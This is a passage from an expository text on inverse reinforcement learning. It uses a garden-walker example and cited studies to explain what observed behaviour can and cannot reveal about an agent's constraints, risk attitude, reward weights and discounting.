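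Suppose the observer in the garden knows that V = 20 and assumes that damage carries no penalty. The observer then assigns a probability of 0.844 to the flowerbed, 0.114 to the path and 0.042 to the footbridge. The walker takes the path. A rule against stepping on flowers would raise the probability of this choice from 0.114 to 0.731, while a rule against the footbridge would raise it only to 0.119. The method therefore infers the rule about flowers first.

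Adding a rule against the footbridge would raise the probability to 1. Forbidding everything the agent didn't do always gives the best fit. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping when another would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. With only one trip observed, the threshold from their experiments would still allow the rule against the footbridge. The observer would then infer that the walker refuses to use the bridge, when it may only have preferred the path. More observations help, and seeing the walker cross the footbridge even once would rule out this mistake.

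In a test on a grid of 81 squares with 100 demonstrations, the method found most of the real constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right of the start, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. As with the distant vase, an agent's behaviour can't reveal a refusal to do something it had no reason to do.

Scobee and Sastry also applied the method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had first inferred the walkers' ordinary preferences from walks without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle from how people went around it, although it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others.

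The volunteers went around the obstacle because it was in the way, so their detour need not reflect their values. Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" for both what an agent may not do and what it can't do. In their example, a car may stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and accelerate slowly because of a weak engine. The method would infer both limits in the same way. To tell a refusal from an inability, the observer has to know from another source what the agent can do.

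The method also requires every demonstration to respect a constraint, so one trampled flower eliminates the rule about flowers. Later methods allow for more uncertainty. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) infers a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single best guess.

A strict refusal to step on flowers is the same as an infinite w, and a two-minute detour cannot distinguish it from w = 3. If the footbridge were closed and the path around took ten minutes instead of six, the walker with w = 3 would cross the flowerbed, but the one that refuses to step on flowers would still go around.

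## What does choosing a more reliable plan reveal?

Suppose someone fences off the flowerbed. That leaves the six-minute path around it and the three-minute footbridge, which is impassable one time in five. The walker takes the path. Neither route does any damage, so concern for the flowers can't explain the choice, but at least three other explanations are possible. The walker may value reaching the gate highly, dislike taking risks, or overestimate how often the bridge is impassable.

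### Different walkers, same path

In this section, the walker always picks the route it rates highest, and each minute reduces its utility by 1. If the bridge is impassable, the walker loses three minutes and never reaches the gate.

A *risk-neutral* agent values a gamble at its average result. The formula used so far, V·p minus the time taken, describes a risk-neutral walker, which prefers the path if V is more than 15. With V = 20, the path scores 14 and the bridge scores 13. With V = 10, the path scores 4 and the bridge scores 5.

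A *risk-averse* agent values a gamble at less than its average result. The usual way to represent this is to convert each possible total return x into a utility, using a curve that flattens as x rises, and then take the average. One such curve is

u(x) = −exp(−0.3x)

A walker with this curve and V = 10 gets a certain return of 4 from the path, which has a utility of −exp(−1.2) = −0.30. The bridge returns 7 if it is open and −3 if it isn't, for an average utility of 0.8 × (−0.12) + 0.2 × (−2.46) = −0.59, so the walker takes the path. It would accept a certain return of 1.76 in place of the bridge, although the bridge returns 5 on average.

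A risk-neutral walker may also choose the path because they underestimate how often the bridge is open. With V = 10, such a walker prefers the path if they believe the bridge is open less than 70% of the time.

| Walker | Path | Bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 20, risk-neutral | 14 | 13 | Path |
| V = 10, risk-neutral | 4 | 5 | Bridge |
| V = 10, risk-averse | −0.30 | −0.59 | Path |
| V = 10, risk-neutral, thinks the bridge is open 60% of the time | 4 | 3 | Path |

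An observer who assumes walkers are risk neutral and have correct beliefs will conclude that anyone who takes the path has a V above 15, which is true of only one of the three walkers who take it. Watching for longer doesn't help, because all three would take the path every day. The risk aversion doesn't have to be strong either. With V = 10, any value above about 0.104 gives the same choice as 0.3.

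### Measuring the value first

The observer can find V by removing the gamble. Suppose the only route to the gate is certain to get there, and someone keeps making it longer. Staying at home returns 0, and a trip of t minutes returns V − t. A larger certain return is higher on any curve that rises with x, so every walker goes if t is less than V and stays at home if t is more. The longest risk-free trip a walker will make therefore measures V alone. A 15-minute trip separates the walker with V = 20, who goes, from the walkers with V = 10, who don't.

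The observer still can't tell the risk-averse walker from the pessimistic one. To separate them, the observer needs a gamble whose odds nobody can misjudge. Suppose the walker can choose between a trip that always takes six minutes and one that takes either two or eight, depending on a fair coin toss. The coin-toss trip averages five minutes, so a risk-neutral walker chooses it, whatever it believes about bridges. The risk-averse walker prefers the six-minute trip, and would accept a guaranteed trip of up to 6.2 minutes to avoid the toss.

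These tests assume that every minute is equally burdensome. If the twentieth minute of a walk is more tiring than the first, an estimate of V based on the longest trip will be too low.

### Learning a risk attitude from behaviour

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem in general. Their agent chooses the policy that maximises

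E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards of its H steps and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The rewards describe the agent's task. U is a utility function in a narrow sense, a rising curve that represents only the agent's risk attitude. If U is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral. If U flattens as it rises, the agent is risk-averse, and if it steepens, the agent seeks risk.

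When the result of every action is certain, U makes no difference to behaviour, because the plan with the largest total reward also has the largest U. This is why the longest risk-free trip measures V. It also means an observer can't learn anything about an agent's risk attitude in a world without chance.

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent's choice may depend on what it has already earned. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, a person can take €50 for certain or gamble on getting €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. An agent whose utility is the square root of its total earnings would choose this way. If the gamble succeeds half the time, then with nothing earned the safe option is worth √50 = 7.07 and the gamble 0.5 × √150 = 6.12. With €1,000 already earned, the safe option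 is worth 32.40 and the gamble 32.77.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an agent's choice depends only on its current state. An observer who leaves past earnings out of the state would see this person make opposite choices in what looks like the same situation, and would have to treat the difference as noise. Some risk-averse agents don't change their minds like this. With the exponential curve in the garden example, the walker makes the same choice regardless of past earnings.

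### What one environment leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer already knows the rewards and only has to find U. Even then, many curves usually fit. They call these curves the *feasible set*.

The garden example shows how large this set can be. Suppose the observer knows that V = 10 and that the walker is right about the bridge. The possible returns are −3, 4 and 7. Only the relative spacing of U matters, so the observer can set U(−3) = 0 and U(7) = 10. The bridge then has an expected utility of 8, and since the walker chose the path, U(4) must be at least 8. A risk-neutral walker would have U(4) = 7, so this one must be risk-averse over these returns. But U(4) could be anywhere from 8 to 10, and the choice puts no further limit on U at other returns.

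This matters when something changes. If someone repairs the bridge so that it is open 90% of the time, using the bridge is worth 9. A walker with U(4) = 8.5 will now use it but one with U(4) = 9.5 will not, so the observer can't predict what the walker will do.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that two curves can fit the same behaviour perfectly but have no best policy in common once the probabilities or the rewards change. Imitation can fail too, since a policy that is almost perfect under one curve can be much worse under the other. Watching the same agent in several environments, such as the walker at bridges of different reliability, reduces the ambiguity.

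They offer two algorithms. CATY-UL tests a curve that the observer proposes. It calculates the highest expected utility anyone could get under that curve, subtracts the expected utility of what the agent actually did, and accepts the curve if the shortfall, added up over all the environments, is small enough. TRACTOR-UL searches for a curve that fits:

1. It starts with any rising curve and works out the best policy under it.
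2. It compares the total rewards that this policy produces with the totals the agent achieved.
3. It lowers the curve at totals that the policy reaches more often than the agent does, and raises it at totals that the agent reaches more often.
4. It adjusts the result so that the curve never falls and is never too steep, and then repeats the process.

If the search starts from a straight line in the garden with V = 10, the best policy is to take the bridge, which returns 7 or −3, while the real walker always gets 4. The algorithm therefore lowers the curve at 7 and −3 and raises it at 4, which bends it like a risk-averse curve. Both algorithms round the rewards, because the number of possible totals would otherwise grow exponentially with the number of steps. With enough data, both are provably accurate with high probability.

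### Fifteen people and a climbing game

Lazzati and Metelli tried their model on 15 members of their lab. The participants considered a five-step game with four levels, in which players start on the second level. On each step, a player has three options: collect the level's standard payment and stay, collect double but have a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or collect nothing and have a one-in-three chance of moving up. The standard payments are €0, €30, €100 and €500. The participants said what they would do at various levels, steps and amounts already earned.

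Ten of the 15 people gave plans that depended on how much they had earned, which a model based only on the current level and step can't represent. Lazzati and Metelli then measured how well different utility curves explained each person's plan. For each curve, they calculated the percentage by which the plan's expected utility fell short of the best possible.

| Curve | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
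| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% |
| Each person's own curve, from simple gambles | 22% |
| Straight line (risk-neutral) | 28% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |

Surprisingly, the square-root curve, which was the same for everyone, fitted better than the curves in the second row for 12 of the 15 people. The second-row curves should have fitted best, because they came from asking each person what chance of winning €5,000 would be as good to them as various certain amounts. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their attitude to a single gamble to a problem with five steps, and that the square root may happen to suit this game.

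Limited planning could also make people look risk-averse here to an observer who assumes they plan perfectly. A risk-neutral player with perfect foresight would start by trying to move up and would earn about €800 on average. But a risk-neutral player who looks only two steps ahead would expect €107 from trying to move up and €108 from taking the double payment, and so would take the double payment.

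For two participants, all four curves had a shortfall of about 1% or less, so their plans revealed almost nothing about their attitude to risk. The same ambiguity appeared when Lazzati and Metelli ran their search algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, on one participant's plan. The curve the algorithm found depended partly on the curve it started from.

### Caution or pessimism?

An agent may also prefer known odds to unknown ones. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colors. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn if a red ball wins $10, and they still do if a black ball wins instead. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, however much people value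 $10.

Singh and colleagues therefore represent a person's attitude to risk by a set of probability distributions instead of a curve. The person judges each option by its average cost under whichever distribution in the set makes that option look worst:

ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], over all q in the set

where Z is the uncertain cost and E_q is its average under the distribution q. A rule of this form is a *coherent risk measure*. If the set contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, the person considers only the worst case. A walker whose set runs from a 20% to a 50% chance that the bridge is out judges the bridge by the 50%. With V = 10 the bridge is then worth 2, so the walker takes the path.

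This model does not distinguish between disliking risk and expecting the worst, and the two are closely related mathematically. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) gives a formula showing that an agent with an exponential curve acts as if it believed the worst, but with a penalty for beliefs far from the true probabilities. The formula implies that the risk-averse walker in the garden acts as though the bridge were out 83% of the time.

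The two models do make different predictions when the stakes change. Under a coherent risk measure, multiplying every cost and reward by the same number never changes a choice. Suppose every cost and reward in the garden shrinks to a quarter of its size, so that V is 2.5, the path takes a minute and a half and the bridge takes 45 seconds. The walker who judges the bridge by a 50% chance of failure still takes the path, but the walker with the exponential curve switches to the bridge, because the curve is almost straight over such small differences.

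### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator. Ten participants had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front randomly kept its speed, accelerated or braked (with probability 0.3 each), or changed lanes (with probability 0.1). The participants knew about these four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, they drove for one minute to train the model and another to test it.

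The method inferred each driver's set of distributions and how much weight the driver put on avoiding each of six things, such as getting too close, falling too far behind and changing acceleration abruptly. It assumed that drivers plan about three seconds ahead and choose by the Boltzmann rule. For every driver, it predicted the gap between the cars with less error than a risk-neutral version did. The reduction ranged from 2.6% to 22.0% and averaged about 11%.

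The largest improvement was for a cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths behind and acted as if the probability of braking were between 0.5 and 0.85. For a driver who stayed about three car lengths behind, the inferred set was close to the true probabilities, and the two models did about equally well. The method made some poor predictions for the cautious driver when the cars were far apart, which Singh and colleagues attribute to too little training data.

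The two models gave similar weights on the six costs for the cautious driver, but very different weights for another driver, who often braked early. For that driver, the risk-neutral model gave a weight of 0.23 to falling behind and 0.19 to getting too close, while the risk-sensitive model gave 0.64 and 0.07. So the risk-neutral model attributed the early braking partly to a weaker wish to keep up, and the risk-sensitive model attributed it to uncertainty about what the other car would do. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver's movements better, but the driver's true weights are unknown.

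The experiment can't separate caution from mistaken beliefs either. The drivers had to learn the probabilities by watching, and someone who had seen several sudden stops might have overestimated how often the car would brake.

### Gains, losses and reference points

People don't always treat risk in the same way. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, they compare each result with a reference point. They tend to avoid risk when results are above it and seek risk when results are below it, and they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Ratliff and Mazumdar use the curve

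v(y) = k₊(y − y₀)^ζ₊ for gains, and −k₋(y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for losses

where y₀ is the reference point. If k₋ is larger than k₊, losses weigh more than gains. If ζ₊ and ζ₋ are below 1, the agent avoids risk over gains and seeks it over losses.

A change in the reference point can reverse what an observer infers from a reliable route. Suppose a walker has V = 20, both k values at 1 and both ζ values at 0.5. If it compares every result with staying at home, the path is worth 3.74 and the bridge 2.95, so it takes the path. If it is in a hurry and counts anything worse than arriving in three minutes as a loss, the path is worth −1.73 and the bridge −0.89, so it takes the bridge. An observer who assumes risk neutrality would conclude from the choice of the bridge that V is less than 15.

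Ratliff and Mazumdar apply the curve at each step to the difference between what the agent gets and what it expected, rather than to the total. Their observer knows the rewards and assumes the agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule. It gradually adjusts the curve's parameters to make the observed actions more probable.

They tested this on simulated agents crossing a grid with good and bad squares, where each move had a 7% chance of going astray. They measured the average distance between the true and inferred action probabilities, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With 1,000 journeys and the right type of curve, the distance was always below 0.05. They then took an agent that avoided risk over gains and sought it over losses, and fitted it with an exponential curve, which can only represent an agent that always avoids risk or always seeks it. The distance was 0.054, compared with 0.015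 for the right type of curve. But the fitted model reproduced the agent's most likely route, so an observer can predict where an agent will go and still be wrong about its attitude to risk.

In another test, simulated passengers decided whether to take a ride at the current price or wait for a cheaper one, using real prices and travel times from Washington, D.C. The results were good (distances of at most 0.013), but because the choices were simulated, they show only that the method works when its model of the passenger is right or nearly right.

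### Danger accepted for a goal

In the garden, avoiding a risk can suggest that the walker values the gate highly. Infants, by contrast, expected an agent to prefer the target for which it had accepted more danger. The two inferences are compatible because the walker could reach the same gate safely, whereas an agent that refused to jump a trench had to give up its target. If the footbridge were the only route, using it would show that a risk-neutral walker's V was above 3.75, and refusing would show that it was below.

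The infants' task also avoids confusing value with risk aversion. Liu and colleagues showed them an agent that jumped a medium trench for one target but refused to jump an identical one for the other. The agent's attitude to danger and its chance of falling were presumably the same each time, so the difference must have come from the targets. The infants seem to have used more than this comparison, since a further analysis found no sign that they attended only to the medium trenches.

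The same reasoning works for the walker. Suppose it can reach either of two gates by a path or a bridge, and the routes to both gates are identical. If it takes the path to one gate and the bridge to the other, the first gate must be worth more to it, unless it seeks risk or has different beliefs about the two bridges. The observer can rank the gates without knowing how risk-averse the walker is, but only because the same agent made both choices. The infants saw a single agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could tell a brave agent from one that badly wanted its target.

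Infants can draw conclusions from danger only if they also expect agents to avoid it. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the agent a choice between two similar targets, one behind a shallow trench and one behind a deep trench. Thirty infants aged 13 months looked for 26.5 seconds when the agent jumped the deep trench and 21.6 seconds when it jumped the shallow one. When a star drew their attention to each trench in turn, they looked longer at the shallow one, so a preference for looking at deep trenches doesn't explain the result.

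The infants had first watched a ball break when it fell into the deeper trenches, so they might just have learned to associate those trenches with something unpleasant. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, over video calls, with 42 infants aged 12 to 15 months and a soft ball that always regained its shape. These infants also expected the agent to avoid the deeper trench.

Adults may pay little attention to how a particular agent feels about danger. Gjata and colleagues asked people how unhappy an agent would be while jumping each trench, and how unhappy it would be if it fell in. Once the depth of the trench was taken into account, these ratings did little or nothing to help predict people's other judgments. However, the agent was a red ball with a smiling face, and nothing suggested that it was braver or more timid than any other.

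## What stays ambiguous when the observer knows how the agent plans?

Suppose that all three routes to the gate are open again and the walker takes the path around. The observer knows the time, damage and reliability of each route, and knows that the walker is risk-neutral, has correct beliefs and always picks the best route. The observer doesn't know V, c and w, the weights the walker puts on reaching the gate, saving time and avoiding damage. Even knowing this much about the planner, the observer can only rule out some combinations of the three weights.

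### The weights that fit one choice

The flowerbed has a utility of V − 4c − w, the path V − 6c and the footbridge 0.8V − 3c. The path is at least as good as the flowerbed if

V − 6c ≥ V − 4c − w, which simplifies to w ≥ 2c.

It is at least as good as the footbridge if

V − 6c ≥ 0.8V − 3c, which simplifies to V ≥ 15c.

The feasible set contains every combination of weights that satisfies both conditions. With c = 1 and V plotted horizontally against w vertically, it extends without limit above and to the right of the point V = 15, w = 2. A walker with V = 16 and w = 2.5 takes the path, and so does one with V = 1,000 and w = 500. As with risk attitude, watching more trips of the same kind adds no information. The set also includes V = c = w = 0, which describes a walker who doesn't care about anything and takes the path by chance.

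If the walker had crossed the flowerbed instead, the observer would have inferred that w ≤ 2c and V ≥ 5c + 5w. Each possible choice corresponds to one region of the map, and the observer can't tell which point in that region describes the walker.

### What a walker's errors add

A Boltzmann-rational walker reveals more, because the frequency of its errors shows how much worse the other routes are. With V = 20, c = 1, w = 3 and β = 1, the walker takes the path 57.6% of the time and each of the other routes 21.2% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio between two frequencies is β times the difference in utility, so an observer who has seen enough trips knows that

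β(w − 2c) = ln(0.576/0.212) = 1

β(0.2V − 3c) = ln(0.576/0.212) = 1.

That makes two equations for four unknowns. One thing the observer can't determine is the overall scale. The walker's choices depend only on β multiplied by utility, and

β(V·p − c·t − w·d) = (β/2)(2V·p − 2c·t − 2w·d).

Doubling V, c and w while halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. An observer therefore cannot distinguish a walker who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares half as much and chooses more carefully.

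The observer also can't tell how much the walker minds losing time. All the walkers in this table take the path 57.6% of the time. The last two columns give each walker's probability of taking the path if something changed.

| β | V | c | w | If the path took ten minutes | If the footbridge closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 0.024 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 2 | 6 | 0.024 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.0005 | 0.731 |
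| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.731 |

The first two walkers differ only in scale and would behave identically in any garden. The last one doesn't mind losing time, so a longer path would make no difference to it. If c isn't zero, setting it to 1 only fixes a unit, as in the earlier examples. Setting β to 1 instead would do the same. But setting both to 1 is an assumption about the walker, and in this garden that assumption singles out V = 20 and w = 3.

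### Rewards that fit any behaviour

In a longer task the observer has to infer a reward for every action in every state, and the ambiguity grows. Ng and Russell observed in 2000 that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward function that gives every action the same number makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does. A reward function that gives 1 for the action the agent was seen to take and 0 for any other also fits. They suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the most, but the agent's own reward function may be a different one.

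Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which reward functions remain possible for an *entropy-regularised* agent, which maximises its expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how varied they are. Like a Boltzmann-rational agent, it chooses by the Boltzmann rule, but it allows for its own later randomness when it values an action, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as though it would act perfectly from then on. The two are the same in the garden, where there is only one choice to make.

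Let v(s) be the value of being in state s, and let a reward one step later count γ times as much as a reward now, with γ less than 1. The value of action a is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)]

where E is the average over the possible next states s′. The probability of the action is

π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − v(s))).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

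r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of value function v gives a reward function that fits the agent's policy perfectly. An observer who knew the agent's actual v could identify its reward function, but the policy alone doesn't determine v.

To see why, we can pick any v and define r by the last formula. If v is the value function for this r, then Q(s,a) is (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s), so exp(βQ(s,a)) is π(a|s) exp(βv(s)). The action probabilities add up to 1, so these exponentials add up to exp(βv(s)), as the definition of the value function requires. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives π(a|s). Cao and colleagues also show that no other value function fits this r, so an agent with this reward function would follow the observed policy.

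Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The observed action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one value of v for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results of this kind to tasks with infinitely many states and actions.

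### What the free function can hide

A small case shows what v can hide. At each step, a person chooses whether to spend the next step indoors or in the garden. Wherever they are, they choose the garden three times out of four. The observer knows that β = 1 and γ = 0.9. All three of these reward functions fit the behaviour perfectly:

| Now | Chooses | Likes choosing the garden | Likes being in the garden | Pays a deposit |
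|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Garden | 1.10 | 0 | −7.90 |
| Indoors | Indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Garden | Garden | 1.10 | 1.22 | 2.10 |
| Garden | Indoors | 0 | 1.22 | 10.00 |

In the last column, the person hates choosing the garden when indoors and loves choosing to go in when in the garden, yet usually chooses the garden from either place. This reward function is the first one with 9 subtracted for choosing the garden and 10 added a step later. Since a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now, the two changes cancel and never affect a decision. The function v can include any number of such changes, so an observer can't tell whether the person enjoys an action for itself or for what it makes possible later.

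The three reward functions give different predictions once the world changes. The table shows how often a person indoors would choose the garden.

| | Likes choosing the garden | Likes being in the garden | Pays a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The door to the garden sticks half the time | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Nothing after this step matters | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.0004 |

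On the last step, a person who likes being in the garden has no reason to go there, because the enjoyment would come too late, and a person who pays the deposit would never get it back.

Adding a deposit is an example of *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Here Φ is −10 in the garden and 0 indoors. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that it can change behaviour when the transition probabilities change. The two claims are compatible because they concern different ways of writing the reward.

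The two descriptions differ in whether the person pays the deposit for trying the door or for arriving in the garden. These are equivalent while the door always opens, so an observer who has only seen it open can't tell which description is right. In the table, the person pays 9 for every attempt, even when the door sticks, which makes attempts less worthwhile and lowers their frequency to 0.37. If the person paid only on arrival, the frequency would stay at 0.75, as Ng and colleagues' result implies.

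### Perfect agents reveal the least

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the ambiguity that different kinds of agent leave about their reward functions. They group together all reward functions that would produce the same policy. An observer can identify the right group but not which of its members is the agent's actual reward function. This ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every member of the group would give the same result.

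For Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised agents with known β, they prove that two reward functions belong to the same group exactly when they differ by potential shaping and *S′-redistribution*. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average, for example by giving more reward when the door opens and less when it sticks. The two kinds of agent usually behave differently, but their behaviour leaves the same ambiguity about the reward.

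An optimal agent leaves the reward more ambiguous. The observer can again choose any value function, which then determines the rewards of the best actions. The reward of any other action only has to be low enough to make that action worse than the best ones, with no limit on how low it can be.

| Agent | What the observer can recover for the same environment |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised | How the agent would rank all policies |
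| Optimal, showing every best action | Which policies are best, but usually not how the rest rank |
| Optimal, sometimes leaving out an equally good action | Not always even which policies are best |

An agent that makes mistakes is more informative than a perfect one. In the garden, the optimal walker takes only the path, so the observer never learns whether it would prefer the flowerbed or the footbridge if the path closed. The Boltzmann-rational walker takes the flowerbed and the footbridge equally often, which shows that it considers them equally good.

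The last row of the table arises when an agent is indifferent between two actions but always takes the same one. A walker with c = 1 and w = 2 finds the path and the flowerbed equally good, and may always take the path out of habit. An observer can't distinguish this walker from one with w = 3. An observer who assumed w = 2 and planned a route for the walker with w = 3 might send it through the flowers.

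### When the ambiguity is harmless

The ambiguity that a Boltzmann-rational agent leaves does no harm if the observer only wants to plan for the agent in the same environment. All the reward functions that fit the policy rank plans in the same order, so the same plan is best under all of them. The observer doesn't need to know β either. Skalse and Abate show that assuming the wrong β makes all the inferred rewards too large or too small by the same factor, which doesn't affect the ranking.

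Scale does matter when comparing people. If two walkers can't both have the gate, an observer might give it to the one with the larger inferred V, but that V may be larger only because the observer has overestimated how carelessly that walker chooses.

The guarantees also disappear if the transition probabilities change, even slightly. Suppose the garden door sticks one time in a hundred. A reward function could assign 9,900 whenever the door sticks and −100 whenever it opens. These rewards cancel out on average (0.01 × 9,900 = 0.99 × 100), so they don't affect behaviour. But if the door starts to stick two times in a hundred, each attempt yields an average reward of 100, and the observer would predict that the person will spend nearly all their time pulling at the door.

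Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can come arbitrarily close to ranking all policies in opposite orders in the new environment. They prove the same for a change in the discount factor γ, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens next.

These are worst cases. Few observers would seriously consider that someone earns 9,900 from a stuck door, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer who knows which reward functions are likely could do better. The guarantee would then depend on that knowledge rather than on the behaviour. The walking example doesn't need such strange rewards. Walkers with c = 0 and c = 1 are both ordinary, and they would react very differently to the longer path.

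### People who are impatient now and patient later

So far, we have assumed that a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each step of delay. Many psychological studies suggest that people discount *hyperbolically* instead. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures their impatience, and can change their mind without learning anything new.

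*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30 and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it is better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

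The observer has to know how the person deals with this conflict. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naïve* agent doesn't foresee its change of mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home.
- A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it goes home without buying anything.

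They then add Boltzmann-style errors to each agent's choices. For the naïve and sophisticated agents, they prove that two reward functions fit the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a modified kind of potential shaping, which raises or lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. They leave open the exact ambiguity for resolute agents.

The gym shows why this matters. These two people would behave identically if both were naïve and had k = 1:

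| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy the results | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Likes buying memberships | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

For both people, buying is worth 1 at the start, and exercising is worth −1 after the purchase. A friend could try to help by working out what each would do if they used a constant discount factor of γ = 0.9. The first person's full plan would be worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so that person should exercise. The second should buy the membership and go home. The friend can't tell from their behaviour which person needs encouragement.

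Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. In almost any environment with a time limit, for every reward function there is another that fits the observed behaviour equally well but leads to a different policy under the other way of discounting. The proof only requires the two ways of discounting to give the next step different weights relative to the present one. The paper also covers agents that give full weight to the next n steps and ignore everything after that. Even an observer who knows n exactly may be unable to work out what such an agent would do if it looked further ahead.

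### The same problem in economics

Economists met this problem in *dynamic discrete choice* models, which represent people who choose repeatedly among a few options, each choice affecting the next. People in these models make no mistakes, but their choices look random because they have passing likes and dislikes that the economist can't see. Rawat and Rust explain that, under a standard assumption about how these hidden tastes vary, the choice probabilities are the same as an entropy-regularised agent's. A low β may therefore reflect many reasons the observer doesn't know about rather than carelessness.

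Economists often want to predict how people will respond to untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, inferred Danish consumers' preferences under this tax and used them to predict the effects of lower taxes. Only summarising past behaviour would have given them little basis for this prediction, because the tax had hardly varied.

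Rawat and Rust count what such an economist has to infer. If nobody knows the discount factor, the rewards or the person's beliefs about the transition probabilities, a task with |S| states and |A| actions has

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

unknowns, while the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. For the person who moves between house and garden, that is 11 unknowns and two observed numbers. The exact total depends on what one counts. Rawat and Rust's formula leaves out one reward in each state and ignores the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Including all four rewards and only the independent probabilities gives nine unknowns, which is still far too many.

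The usual remedy is to assume values for most of the unknowns. Economists often treat the discount factor as known and assume *rational expectations*, that is, that people's beliefs about the transition probabilities are correct. In the house and garden example, this leaves four unknown rewards and only two observed numbers. Economists can then determine the rewards by choosing an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward they claim to know. For example, Lee, Sudhir and Wang, in a 2026 study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust discuss, assume that a reader who gives up on a story gets zero reward from then on.

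An observer can't detect a wrong anchor from the model's fit, because the fit is perfect whether the anchor is right or wrong. If the observer assumes that choosing to be indoors always has a reward of 0, the only reward function left is that of a person who likes choosing the garden. This reward function is the logarithm of the observed probabilities plus a constant. Rawat and Rust call it a "trivial estimator" because anyone can calculate it without considering the future.

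Another common assumption is that rewards depend only on the state. In the house and garden example, the only explanation this leaves is that the person likes *being* in the garden, with the rewards determined up to a constant. Both assumptions sound reasonable, but they lead to different predictions for the last step. The state-only assumption can work well when it is true. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, a method that imitated earlier behaviour failed completely, but a method that tried to separate the reward from the effects of the environment let the robot learn a new way to crawl.

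Sometimes the observer doesn't need to choose between the possible reward functions. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), whose results Rawat and Rust summarise, show that some predictions about a changed environment are the same for every reward function that fits. Closing the footbridge, for example, removes one route and leaves the difference between the other two unchanged, so the observer can predict that the walker will take the path 73.1% of the time without knowing V, c, w or β.

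## Can goals be recovered when the agent's rationality is also unknown?

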